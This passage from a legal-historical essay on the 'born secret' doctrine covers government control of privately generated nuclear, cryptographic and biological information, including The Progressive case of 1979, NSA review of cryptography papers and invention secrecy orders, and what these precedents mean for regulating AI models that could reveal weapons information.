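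In October 1969 Brueckner reported his progress to the government. In an oral history held by the American Institute of Physics, he recalls going to the Commission's headquarters and telling the director of classification in person. Officials ordered him and Siegel to suspend their work immediately because the method was too close to the physics of the hydrogen bomb. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail.

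Brueckner had worked at Los Alamos and had led a review of laser fusion for the government's fusion programme, so officials suspected him of selling what he had learned from that work. John Nuckolls, a physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, had been working secretly on laser fusion since 1960, using a different design, but Brueckner and Siegel thought they had invented something new. If Brueckner reached his design independently, his work overlapped with a government secret that he could not have looked up.

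The complete halt did not last. According to Physics Today's *AEC Classifies Brueckner Idea For a Fusion Reactor*, Brueckner filed nine patent applications, which the Commission promptly classified as Restricted Data at the Secret level, but it allowed his theoretical calculations to continue. Patent law helped the Commission monitor inventors. The 1954 Act required anyone who made a generally useful discovery in atomic energy to report it to the Commission or apply for a patent within 90 days, and it required the patent office to notify the Commission of such applications.

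For cases like this one, the Commission used "no-fund contracts", an arrangement from the 1950s. The government paid the company nothing, and the company accepted secrecy obligations in return for permission to continue its work. These contracts gave officials a legal basis for secrecy that did not depend on the disputed reading of the Act. The Commission's general counsel had earlier called the idea of a regulation forcing private people into contracts "very unorthodox".

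Siegel complained to the newspapers that the government was silencing his company, KMS. In May 1972 the Commission allowed Nuckolls to discuss laser fusion at a public conference, and that September he published the basic method in *Nature*. Secrecy had kept KMS from discussing its ideas openly, and now its competitors could read about a similar idea, so the company lost much of its commercial lead. Laser fusion never produced commercial power, because the lasers of the time were too weak.

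### John Aristotle Phillips's term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. He wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him on the condition that Dyson would give him no classified information.

Time later reported that the government had to classify the paper and that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap its author, Phillips. Zhang and Henderson also write that the government classified the paper and made distributing it illegal. Neither account names the official responsible or describes an order. Quist omits Phillips from his list of controversies over private Restricted Data, and he dates the first formal determination under the later rules to 2001.

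The disagreement may come from the doctrine itself. Read strictly, the doctrine made any Restricted Data in the paper secret as soon as Phillips typed it, so nobody had to classify the paper. An official who told him this would have been describing the law, but a journalist could easily have reported the conversation as an act of classification. Apart from the *Progressive* dispute, Phillips is the best example after 1946 of someone without a clearance re-deriving weapons information, but the evidence that the government used the Act against him is too weak to make his paper a precedent.

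### The SILEX process

On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), a process developed by an Australian company, was Restricted Data. This was the first formal determination under the 1998 rule on private information.

SILEX is the most orderly of the episodes. Research on a new isotope separation method could begin in the open under the "reasonable potential" rule, and a named official later decided in writing about part of it. The case provides little guidance on how the government would treat a lone researcher who wanted to publish, because anyone who plans to enrich uranium commercially in the United States needs a federal licence and so has to cooperate with regulators. Quist, writing the following year, still listed *The Progressive* as the only private party the government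 had taken to court over a refusal.

### Why most people complied

| Episode | Creator | Official demand | Legal or practical pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania book, 1945–47 | Nine scientists without clearances | Remove the section on bomb design | Threat of an official objection to the publisher | Authors agreed to the cut |
| *Scientific American*, 1950 | Hans Bethe, a former Los Alamos physicist | Withhold the article, later reduced to cuts | Telegram and negotiation | Article published with cuts, 3,000 copies burned |
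| Gas centrifuges, 1960s | Four companies | End the research | Access permits | All four stopped |
| Laser fusion, from 1969 | KMS Industries and a former government physicist | Suspend the work | Threat of jail, secrecy on patent applications | Restricted work continued, then partial declassification |
| Student bomb design, 1976 | John Aristotle Phillips | Accounts unclear | No documented order | No known lawsuit |
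| SILEX, 2001 | Australian company | Treat some information as Restricted Data | Written determination by the Secretary | No lawsuit by 2002 |

Officials obtained nearly all of these results without seeking a court order. They were most effective against companies, which needed permits, patents, enriched uranium or government customers, and less effective against writers. The Pennsylvania scientists and Piel gave way on particular passages but still meant to publish the rest, and Piel and Siegel both used the press against the Commission. Once the Atomic Energy Act was in force, criminal penalties backed the Commission's requests, so recipients may have taken even a polite letter as an order.

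A biological version of the law would give officials much less of this practical power. A university laboratory does not need a federal permit or controlled materials to train a model on public DNA sequences. The government could still threaten to withdraw research grants, but a privately funded developer could ignore that threat. Against such a developer, officials would have to rely on the statute itself, the least tested part of the nuclear system.

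The known episodes are also a biased sample, because successful suppression may never become public and several of these cases are known largely because somebody complained. In a letter to Physics Today, a fusion researcher claimed that the Department of Energy, with help from the British government, had stopped an English journal from publishing his paper. He also alleged that the Commission had once sought help from a Soviet editor at a journal in Vienna. Such interventions, if they happened, would rarely leave a public trace.

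Other people may have censored themselves. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that outsiders dared not publish anything "except what they know to be stale". He was campaigning for looser rules, and the restrictions then covered much more reactor technology than they do now. The record would also omit any cases in which officials took Bradbury's advice and let a correct design appear without comment so as not to confirm it.

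### AI models and nuclear secrets

An AI company that wants to keep nuclear secrets out of its model's answers faces the same difficulty as Bethe's publisher. Its staff can ask the model about weapons, but without clearances they cannot check the answers against the government's classification guides. Officials with clearances can check them, but if they tell the company exactly which answer was dangerous, they confirm that it was correct. They could avoid some of this disclosure by running the tests themselves and reporting only a general result, or by working with company employees who hold clearances.

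Zhang and Henderson think private conversations with officials might be enough for a few large companies. They want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for everyone else, since smaller developers will eventually reach the same capability. They would prioritize open models that may contain nuclear information in their weights, and systems that can do scientific research on their own and might reconstruct a secret using other software.

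They also believe that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, could issue a subpoena requiring a developer to let officials examine a suspect model's outputs. A subpoena would be stronger than a request, and the 1954 Act allows the Attorney General to ask a court to enforce it.

Companies have a further reason to cooperate. Several have warned publicly that their models may soon help people make weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and Henderson suggest that prosecutors could use such warnings to argue that a company had "reason to believe" its model would cause harm. A company that had never tested its model or discussed the risk would be harder to prosecute on this theory. The law could therefore discourage the candour that government testing depends on, unless officials promise some protection to developers who come forward.

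## The Progressive case of 1979

*The Progressive* was a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1979 it refused to withhold an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, although nearly everyone else in its position had agreed to withhold such material. A federal court order then kept the magazine from printing the article for six months.

### The article and the injunction

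In 1978 the editor of *The Progressive*, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland to investigate secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, interviewing officials and visiting weapons factories and museums, according to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded centre near Chicago, wrote the book. They were not neutral, because two of them had advised Morland on technical points and all four later gave evidence for the defence.

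Day sent a draft to several reviewers in February 1979. One of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print the article and, when the editors disagreed, passed the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department a copy and asked it to check the article's accuracy. In his ruling on the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) wrote that the department received that copy on 27 February, but DeVolpi and colleagues place the editors' decision to send it in early March.

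Two senior officials concluded that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data at the Secret level. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned Knoll and Day and asked them not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary met the magazine's representatives and offered to help them rewrite the secret passages so the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order, and the government sued the following day.

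The local federal judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Robert Warren, a judge in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, which stopped publication while the two sides prepared their evidence. On 26 March he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a final decision. To get the injunction, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win, without yet proving its whole case, and that publishing the article in the meantime would cause irreparable harm. Warren also had to consider the public interest and the harm to each side.

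Warren based his decision on affidavits, which are sworn written statements, so neither side could cross-examine the other's experts. He declined to appoint his own experts because he thought they would only add more conflicting opinions. Secrecy also made it harder for the defence to answer the government. In May the magazine printed excerpts from both sides' affidavits as *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979), with an editor's note explaining that five physicists who had signed similar statements for the defence could not legally read the article. The Justice Department had refused to clear three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to accept clearances. Knoll, Day and Morland also declined clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy, so their own lawyers could not tell them what happened in the closed sessions.

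### How the secret came out

While the injunction was in force, similar information kept appearing elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had declassified it by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused on 15 June, ruling that the mistake did not put the report in the public domain. His opinion was secret, and the defendants could not get permission to read it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in an encyclopedia of First Amendment law.

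The Argonne physicists had meanwhile written to Senator John Glenn about published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. Hansen had not seen Morland's article. The *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, published his letter on 16 September.

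The government then asked to have its own case dismissed as moot, meaning that a court had nothing useful left to decide. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's published entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, gives the outcome as "DISMISSED", without reasons. According to MTSU, the appeals court also vacated, or cancelled, the injunction, but the published entry does not mention this. The Progressive ran the article as the cover story of its November issue. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the disclosures.

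Hansen's letter seems to confirm a prediction in one of the defence affidavits that another reporter would soon uncover the same information. But it is an imperfect example of re-derivation, because by September anyone following the lawsuit could learn from it that an amateur could reach the secret and that Morland was largely right. When DeVolpi and colleagues read Morland's draft in February, they could not tell how closely his diagrams matched real warheads. A month later, Warren's published opinion reported an affidavit supporting the government from Hans Bethe, the physicist whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe wrote that parts of the manuscript described "the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons". Norris Bradbury had foreseen this problem in the Pennsylvania dispute of 1945.

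### *Near v. Minnesota* and the Pentagon Papers

American courts start from a heavy presumption that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. Warren thought the government had overcome that presumption under two tests from earlier Supreme Court cases.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut down a scandalous newspaper. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes added that in wartime nobody would question that a government could prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, but it became the basis of the national security exception to the freedom to publish.

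The second test comes from *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The newspapers won six to three, and the justices gave differing reasons. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by one colleague, voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. He did believe that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, so under his test even probable harm is not enough to block publication.

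Warren argued that Morland's article fell within the *Near* exception because war had changed since 1931. Nuclear war could begin without warning, so he compared publishing technical information about the hydrogen bomb to publishing troop movements in wartime. The defendants answered that the country was at peace. The comparison also leaves out a difference in timing. An enemy who learns a ship's sailing date can sink it that week, but a government that learns the principle of the hydrogen bomb still has years of work to do.

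Warren's use of Stewart's test is harder to defend, because he left out the word "surely". His version requires "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", and his conclusions of law relied on the "likelihood" of such an injury. His factual findings, by contrast, go from possibility to certainty. He found that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation move faster and "could" reduce the time that certain countries needed, but then found that publication "will result" in direct and immediate damage by speeding those countries up. The findings are consistent if any acceleration counts as damage in itself, but then "immediate" loses most of its meaning. In a law review comment, *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, Bennett (1980) called that broadening an "impermissible misapplication" of the national security exception.

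Stewart's test also has a weakness that supports Warren's ruling. Technical information almost never causes harm until somebody else decides to use it, so a judge who demanded certainty could probably never block publication of a weapon design, however dangerous. The Supreme Court has not had to decide whether the First Amendment requires that result.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government claimed it could censor information "originating in the public domain" if somebody drew the pieces together in a way that made them dangerous. It reasoned that scattered facts may be useless to a reader who doesn't know which ones matter. Public literature suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, and according to one government affidavit, it mixed correct hints with incorrect ones. A writer who picks out the correct hints and puts them in order has added something, even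 if each hint was already in print.

Warren accepted much of this. He wrote that Morland had needed expertise to recognise relevant information and ask the right questions. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few other readers could have done. Warren also wrote that French physicists in the late 1930s left an important step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year, although the step seems elementary now.

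Warren based his decision partly on synthesis, but he also found that the article contained concepts "not found in the public realm." His ruling therefore does not establish that the government can suppress an article in which every fact and inference has already appeared in public.

James Goodale, a senior executive and lawyer at the New York Times Company, wrote the most concise objection a few days before the injunction. In *‘Born Classified’* (1979), he argued that all invention combines facts in the public domain. If the combination can be secret when the parts are not, the government can classify almost any new idea in the field. Goodale had an interest in a narrow rule because his employer had fought the Pentagon Papers case, but he identified a real problem. Warren offered no way to tell a dangerous combination from ordinary research except by judging how much harm it might do.

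The defence also disputed how much Morland had added. One affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive* stated that a physicist could reach the ideas in his article "not within years, but within hours". Several signers pointed to an encyclopedia article on the hydrogen bomb, with a diagram, by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Another affidavit argued that people who work with classified documents find it hard to judge what outsiders can deduce without them. One signer conceded, however, that Morland's article might gather public information in a way nobody had done before.

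Bethe and Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the government's Livermore laboratory who supported the magazine, continued the argument in private letters after the injunction. Morland (2002) published the exchange in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government declassified the secret parts. Kidder referred Bethe to documents that, he argued, together proved the central principle had not been secret since 1976. They included magazine reports of a talk by a Soviet physicist and a Japanese research paper. Livermore's own classification officer wrote in a letter that German scientists without clearances understood the principle. One of them also knew that the United States classified it.

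In his detailed reply in April, Bethe went through the documents one at a time, except for the classification officer's letter, which had not reached him. He thought only one of them was really important, a magazine report of the Soviet physicist's talk, and even that report did not connect the principle with hydrogen bombs. Bethe wrote that a foreign scientist might make the connection by reading it alongside a second magazine article, but would have to be "very astute". He added that the most creative scientists "do not usually read very much". Kidder replied that they agreed about what each published article contained, but disagreed about how likely somebody was to collect the documents and what that person could then deduce.

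Kidder had identified the exact point of disagreement. Whether a synthesis reveals a secret depends on how capable and determined its readers are, and a judge cannot learn that by checking whether its sentences have already been published. Kidder believed that Bethe gave way in the last letter, a cryptic handwritten note, but this is Kidder's interpretation, as reported by the man whose article was at issue. The court never saw the full correspondence.

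### Time, irreversible mistakes and the public's need to know

Warren worried that Morland's article might help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys in developing a hydrogen bomb, though he did not think it was a set of instructions. He accepted that the work requires a large industrial base and many skilled scientists, and wrote, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the knowledge was harder to obtain than the defendants claimed.

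One government affidavit stated that the existing hydrogen-bomb powers had taken from two to nine years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Bethe found the French case especially telling, and told Kidder that France had needed ten years despite having excellent scientists and a strong desire for the weapon. (The true interval was about eight years, because Bethe misdated the first French atomic test, which took place in 1960.) He worried most about South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not find the main idea by themselves, and wrote that Morland's article would serve it to them "on a platter".

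The defence replied that the idea was a small part of building a hydrogen bomb. DeVolpi and colleagues noted that the draft gave no sizes, proportions or precise shapes, and estimated that a country starting from it would need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Any nation that could afford such a programme could employ physicists to work out the idea. Kidder argued that the supply of fissile material was the real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons, and that trust in secrecy distracted governments from controlling it. Later history does not settle the matter, because experts dispute whether any country has successfully developed a hydrogen bomb since 1979, and any country that failed or never tried may have lacked the materials or the motive.

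Warren then weighed what he called the "disparity of risk" between the two possible errors. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously damage its First Amendment rights, but a later court could correct him. Wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would be irreversible. He reasoned that people must be alive to exercise free speech.

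This argument is flawed because it ignores how likely the disaster is. If a catastrophe would be a million times worse than the loss of an article, a judge who multiplies the harm by its probability should suppress the article whenever the chance of catastrophe is greater than one in a million. Warren never estimated the chance. The *New York Times* had warned against this kind of reasoning in its Pentagon Papers brief, which Goodale quotes. The newspaper argued that the probability of disaster must be "very high, near to certainty", because anything less would allow the exception to swallow the rule.

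An injunction can do irreversible harm too, since readers cannot take part in a debate that has ended. In 1949 a committee of leading scientists advised the government against developing the hydrogen bomb, and its report stayed secret until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues believe that a public debate might have delayed the weapon. But their example supports openness about policy more than openness about weapon design, because the committee warned mainly about the bomb's unlimited destructive power.

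Finally, Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to discuss nuclear policy. The government wanted to remove only certain passages, and the magazine could have printed its criticism of secrecy without them. According to one affidavit, the two passages that contained the basic idea totaled just eleven lines. Even the Argonne physicists, after reading the draft, told the magazine that it needed extensive revision, and they felt that Morland could have made his case with much less detail.

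Knoll and Day saw the details as evidence that official secrecy did not work. Their best proof was that an amateur had described the bomb correctly. Day also thought that the mystique around the weapon discouraged the public from questioning the arms race while doing little to stop foreign governments. Even a reader who finds this unconvincing may object to Warren's question. Publishers do not normally have to show that the public needs what they print, and a judge who asks them to shifts part of the burden of proof from the government to the press.

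### Did the statute matter?

Warren gave several reasons for treating the Pentagon Papers case differently. For example, the Vietnam documents were historical, and he thought the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment. But he wrote that the "most vital difference" was that a specific statute now applied. Congress had made it a crime to communicate Restricted Data in certain circumstances and had authorised injunctions against it. The distinction was serious because several justices in 1971 had stressed that Congress had given the government no such power over newspapers.

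In his fifth conclusion of law, however, Warren stated that the danger would justify a preliminary injunction "even in the absence of statutory authorization". If that is true, it is hard to see how the statute could have been vital.

The two statements are consistent if read as alternative grounds for the same order. Judges often give more than one reason in case a higher court rejects the first. On that reading, the Act gave the government a clear right to ask for an injunction, and the predicted harm made the injunction constitutional with or without the Act. But the born-secret doctrine then plays little part in the decision. Warren did not use the phrase "born secret" in his opinion, though the government had relied on the idea in its briefs. He found that publishing these particular passages would cause grave harm, so he never had to decide whether a court could suppress Restricted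 Data whose publication would be harmless.

Goodale doubted that the Atomic Energy Act covered magazines at all. It forbids communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data, but it does not mention publishing. The Espionage Act uses similar language, and the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case had concluded that Congress deliberately left publication out of the section at issue there. Goodale suspected that the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had copied the older law. Warren answered only that he was "convinced" that the terms included publishing in a magazine. He cited no legislative history and did not analyze the wording.

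### What the defendants had "reason to believe"

The Act also required the government to show that the defendants had "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Knoll had sworn that he was "totally convinced" the article would benefit the country, but Warren found that the government had met this requirement.

Warren explained this finding very briefly, writing that he had concluded from the documents that not all the data were publicly available in the same form, if they were available at all. That conclusion is about the data and does not show what Knoll, Day or Morland knew. Warren seems to have treated "reason to believe" as an objective standard, under which a sincere belief that publication is harmless does not help if a reasonable person in the same position would have seen the danger.

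Other parts of the record would have supported the finding better. Day had told the department in his letter that the article contained technical information about the design and manufacture of hydrogen weapons. Officials then warned the editors twice, on 1 and 2 March, that publication would help other nations. Warren recorded these events but did not explicitly connect them to the defendants' state of mind. Relying on the warnings would have created a problem, because officials could then establish part of the offence themselves by telephoning a writer to say her work was dangerous.

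The standard is especially awkward for people without access to classified information. One person who gave an affidavit in the case wrote that they were in no position to know whether a given set of information was restricted under federal law. Warren also described the required belief more loosely than Congress had. The Act requires the defendant to have reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or secure an advantage. Warren asked whether publication itself would have those effects, without considering who would use the article and for what purpose.

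### The scientists' brief and recombinant DNA

The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, filed a friend-of-the-court brief. According to Warren, the group urged the magazine to recognise the damage the article could do to non-proliferation and the First Amendment. The group also expected similar disputes over other technologies, including recombinant DNA, a technique then only a few years old for joining genetic material from different sources. It said such research might one day reveal means of destruction that "ought not be published", while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

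The Federation thought a courtroom was a poor place to settle such conflicts. It did not conclude that biology should have its own Atomic Energy Act, but recommended a negotiated solution. Warren liked the idea enough to delay his order for a few hours on 26 March. He offered the parties a panel of five cleared mediators, with two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would have had ten days to discuss the disputed passages. Warren warned that he would issue the injunction if either side declined, and he issued it that day.

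### Weight as a precedent

The New York Review of Books said the case ended "in comedy", but noted that no American court had previously granted a preliminary injunction to stop something from being published. The case is a weak legal precedent. One district judge decided it, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. He held no trial and ruled only that the government was likely to win. The appeals court dismissed the case without ruling on his reasoning, and the Supreme Court never considered it. MTSU states that Judge Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent", which can be true only in the sense that lawyers may cite it and later judges may find it persuasive.

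The dismissal also left undecided the government's argument, added on appeal, that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all. Both sides had reasons to be content with that. The government avoided a possible defeat in a higher court, and much of the press had feared that the magazine would lose there and weaken First Amendment protection for everyone. Goodale, who thought the born-classified theory was dangerous, had advised against seeking a final decision even before Warren issued the injunction.

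## Publication controls without such a law: physics, cryptography and biology

Judge Warren thought the danger of Morland's article would have justified his injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. No other field of research has a comparable statute, so officials and scientists who wanted to keep dangerous results secret have had to use persuasion, patents and grants.

### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–40

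In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, showed that neutrons could split the uranium atom. By March 1939 experiments indicated that each split released two or three more neutrons, which could split other atoms. Many physicists realised that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working at Columbia University, feared that Germany would build one first. From February 1939 he urged physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject.

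The first scientist to publish a discovery usually gets the credit, so Szilard's group needed a way to protect that credit for scientists who withheld their results. Under the plan described in Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, authors would send papers to a journal as usual, to establish the date, and ask the editor to hold them back. The major journals and most of the American and British physicists agreed. But communication with the French team under Frédéric Joliot was difficult, some Americans saw no need for secrecy, and the plan did not take effect in 1939.

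The government's Advisory Committee on Uranium had no interest in controlling information, and in April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a formal system through the National Research Council, a body of scientists outside government. His committee reviewed papers on fission before publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print these papers with their original dates. American physicists were therefore censoring themselves, without any law requiring it, some 18 months before their country entered the war.

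The most important paper they withheld was probably one that reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. The American measurement indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would be an excellent moderator. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and rejected graphite. They relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments.

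This is good evidence that withholding a result can delay a rival, because the American paper could have alerted the Germans to their mistake. But American secrecy did not cause the mistake, and nobody could have counted on the Germans making it. A German team that had measured correctly would have lost very little by not seeing the paper. Quist claims only that the German programme "might have been significantly different" if its scientists had seen the American results. Even with a working graphite reactor, the Germans would have had to make plutonium in quantity, extract it and design a weapon around it.

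Voluntary censorship also let information out. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld a paper on making the element later named plutonium. Shortly afterwards *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on the neighbouring element, neptunium, which contained a clue to the same idea. Some British scientists were so annoyed that their embassy made an official protest. The missing articles also gave the secrecy away, because a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

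Secrecy slowed the Americans as well. Quist thinks Breit and Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, probably delayed the American bomb significantly by keeping too much from their colleagues. Briggs, for example, failed to pass on an early draft of a British report that found a bomb was feasible.

The physicists had advantages that the developers of biological AI models lack. Many of them knew each other and feared the same enemy, and they relied on a few journals to reach their readers. A developer can upload a model without asking an editor.

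### The National Security Agency and academic cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, few people outside the agency took much interest in cryptography, the science of making codes. Then university researchers made several major advances, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

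In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break the law on exporting weapons technology. The work in question included research by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The institute went ahead, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure of their universities' legal support. The government did nothing, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, tells the story in a study for the National Academy of Sciences. (He is not the historian Wellerstein,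 who wrote about the Pennsylvania scientists.)

In a 1978 interview with the journal *Science*, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, indicated that he would like authority similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reproduces part of the interview and part of a speech he gave three months later. In the speech, he said he knew of no limit on publishing private cryptographic research within the United States. He feared that academics would publicly repeat some of the NSA's code-breaking successes, and that foreign governments would then improve their codes. But he also said that any restriction on domestic publishing should be approached "most cautiously".

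The NSA had some influence over grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university research, agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but would not accept objections without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from two computer scientists, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. He warned that publishing their results could seriously harm national security and suggested that the NSA might fund them instead. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money because he did not know what would happen if it classified his work and he refused to comply. He called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies".

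The foundation gave Adleman his grant that December on the condition that he let it review any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

The NSA also tried to get Congress to limit publication and failed, according to the Encryption Compendium, an online guide. The agency turned to a voluntary scheme from a nine-member study group that the American Council on Education had formed in 1980. The group included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. It considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because it felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It had not sought security clearances for its members.

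Under the voluntary scheme, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would return each one promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor their publishers had to follow the advice.

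By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. Wallerstein gives no figure for papers that authors chose not to send. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through review, especially because the journal and the agency looked at each manuscript at the same time. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, judged that the scheme had failed and called for legislation.

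On the available figures, the NSA had a weak case for born-secret powers. It objected to very few papers and resolved those cases by talking to the authors. Wallerstein also points out that businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could have harmed national security. Secrecy poses a similar problem in biology, because research on how pathogens cause disease also helps develop vaccines and treatments.

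He doubted that the scheme would work elsewhere. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography every day and had the expertise to judge the papers. No federal agency knows biological AI as well, and many more people work on it. The government also kept its export controls on encryption, which later led to court rulings on whether computer code is speech.

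### Secrecy orders on inventions

One member of the study group, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, opposed even voluntary review. He thought basic research was hard to separate from directly applicable knowledge, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. In October 1977 his university had applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office had told him that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason, end date or indication of how to appeal.

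The office was using the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the closest equivalent to the born-secret rule in American law outside nuclear energy. Under the Act, the Patent Office shows defence agencies the applications that may interest them. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent, even if the inventor has never had any connection with the government.

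| | Restricted Data | Invention secrecy order |
|---|---|---|
| Start of secrecy | When someone creates the information | When the Patent Office issues an order |
| Official decision | None required by the statute | An agency head must judge disclosure harmful |
| Creator who never seeks a patent | Covered | Not covered |
| Duration | Until officials declassify it | Renewed annually in peacetime |
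| First Amendment test by 1980 | One preliminary ruling, in *The Progressive*, case | None |

Inventors can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Inman told *Science* that if Davida had published in an academic journal, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". The House Committee on Government Operations thought this left private inventors with a poor choice between publishing and losing ownership of the idea, or seeking a patent and risking having the government confiscate it. Developers who intend to give their models away lose little by publishing without a patent, so the Act would almost never apply to an open biological AI model.

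The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978. Inman called it a "bureaucratic error" because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He had personally approved another order, on a cheap voice scrambler invented in Seattle, after his reviewers disagreed about it. He said the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. The Patent Office lifted that order in October, after both cases had caused a public outcry.

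Most secrecy orders attracted no such attention. The number in force rose from 3,435 in the summer of 1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next 20 years. Congress had allowed orders to continue without review during the national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950, and for six months afterwards. That arrangement lasted until March 1979. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945. By 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Even a law that requires a separate decision for each invention can therefore keep thousands of ideas secret with little outside scrutiny.

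### Journals and the bird flu papers

During *The Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists predicted that biology would face similar disputes. In August 2002, as concern about bioterrorism grew, the American Society for Microbiology adopted a policy of screening papers submitted to its journals for "information that could be put to inappropriate use". The policy resembled the work of Breit's committee, and Quist mentions it in a footnote to his account of that committee. But Breit's system covered a whole field, while the society could screen only its own journals, so an author it turned away could try another publisher.

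In 2011 and 2012 scientists and officials argued over whether journals should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had led experiments that changed the virus in ways that could make it more dangerous to people. Their teams had finished the experiments and written the papers before the argument began. Withholding details could limit how many people learned the methods, but it could not undo the work or remove the risk of a laboratory accident.

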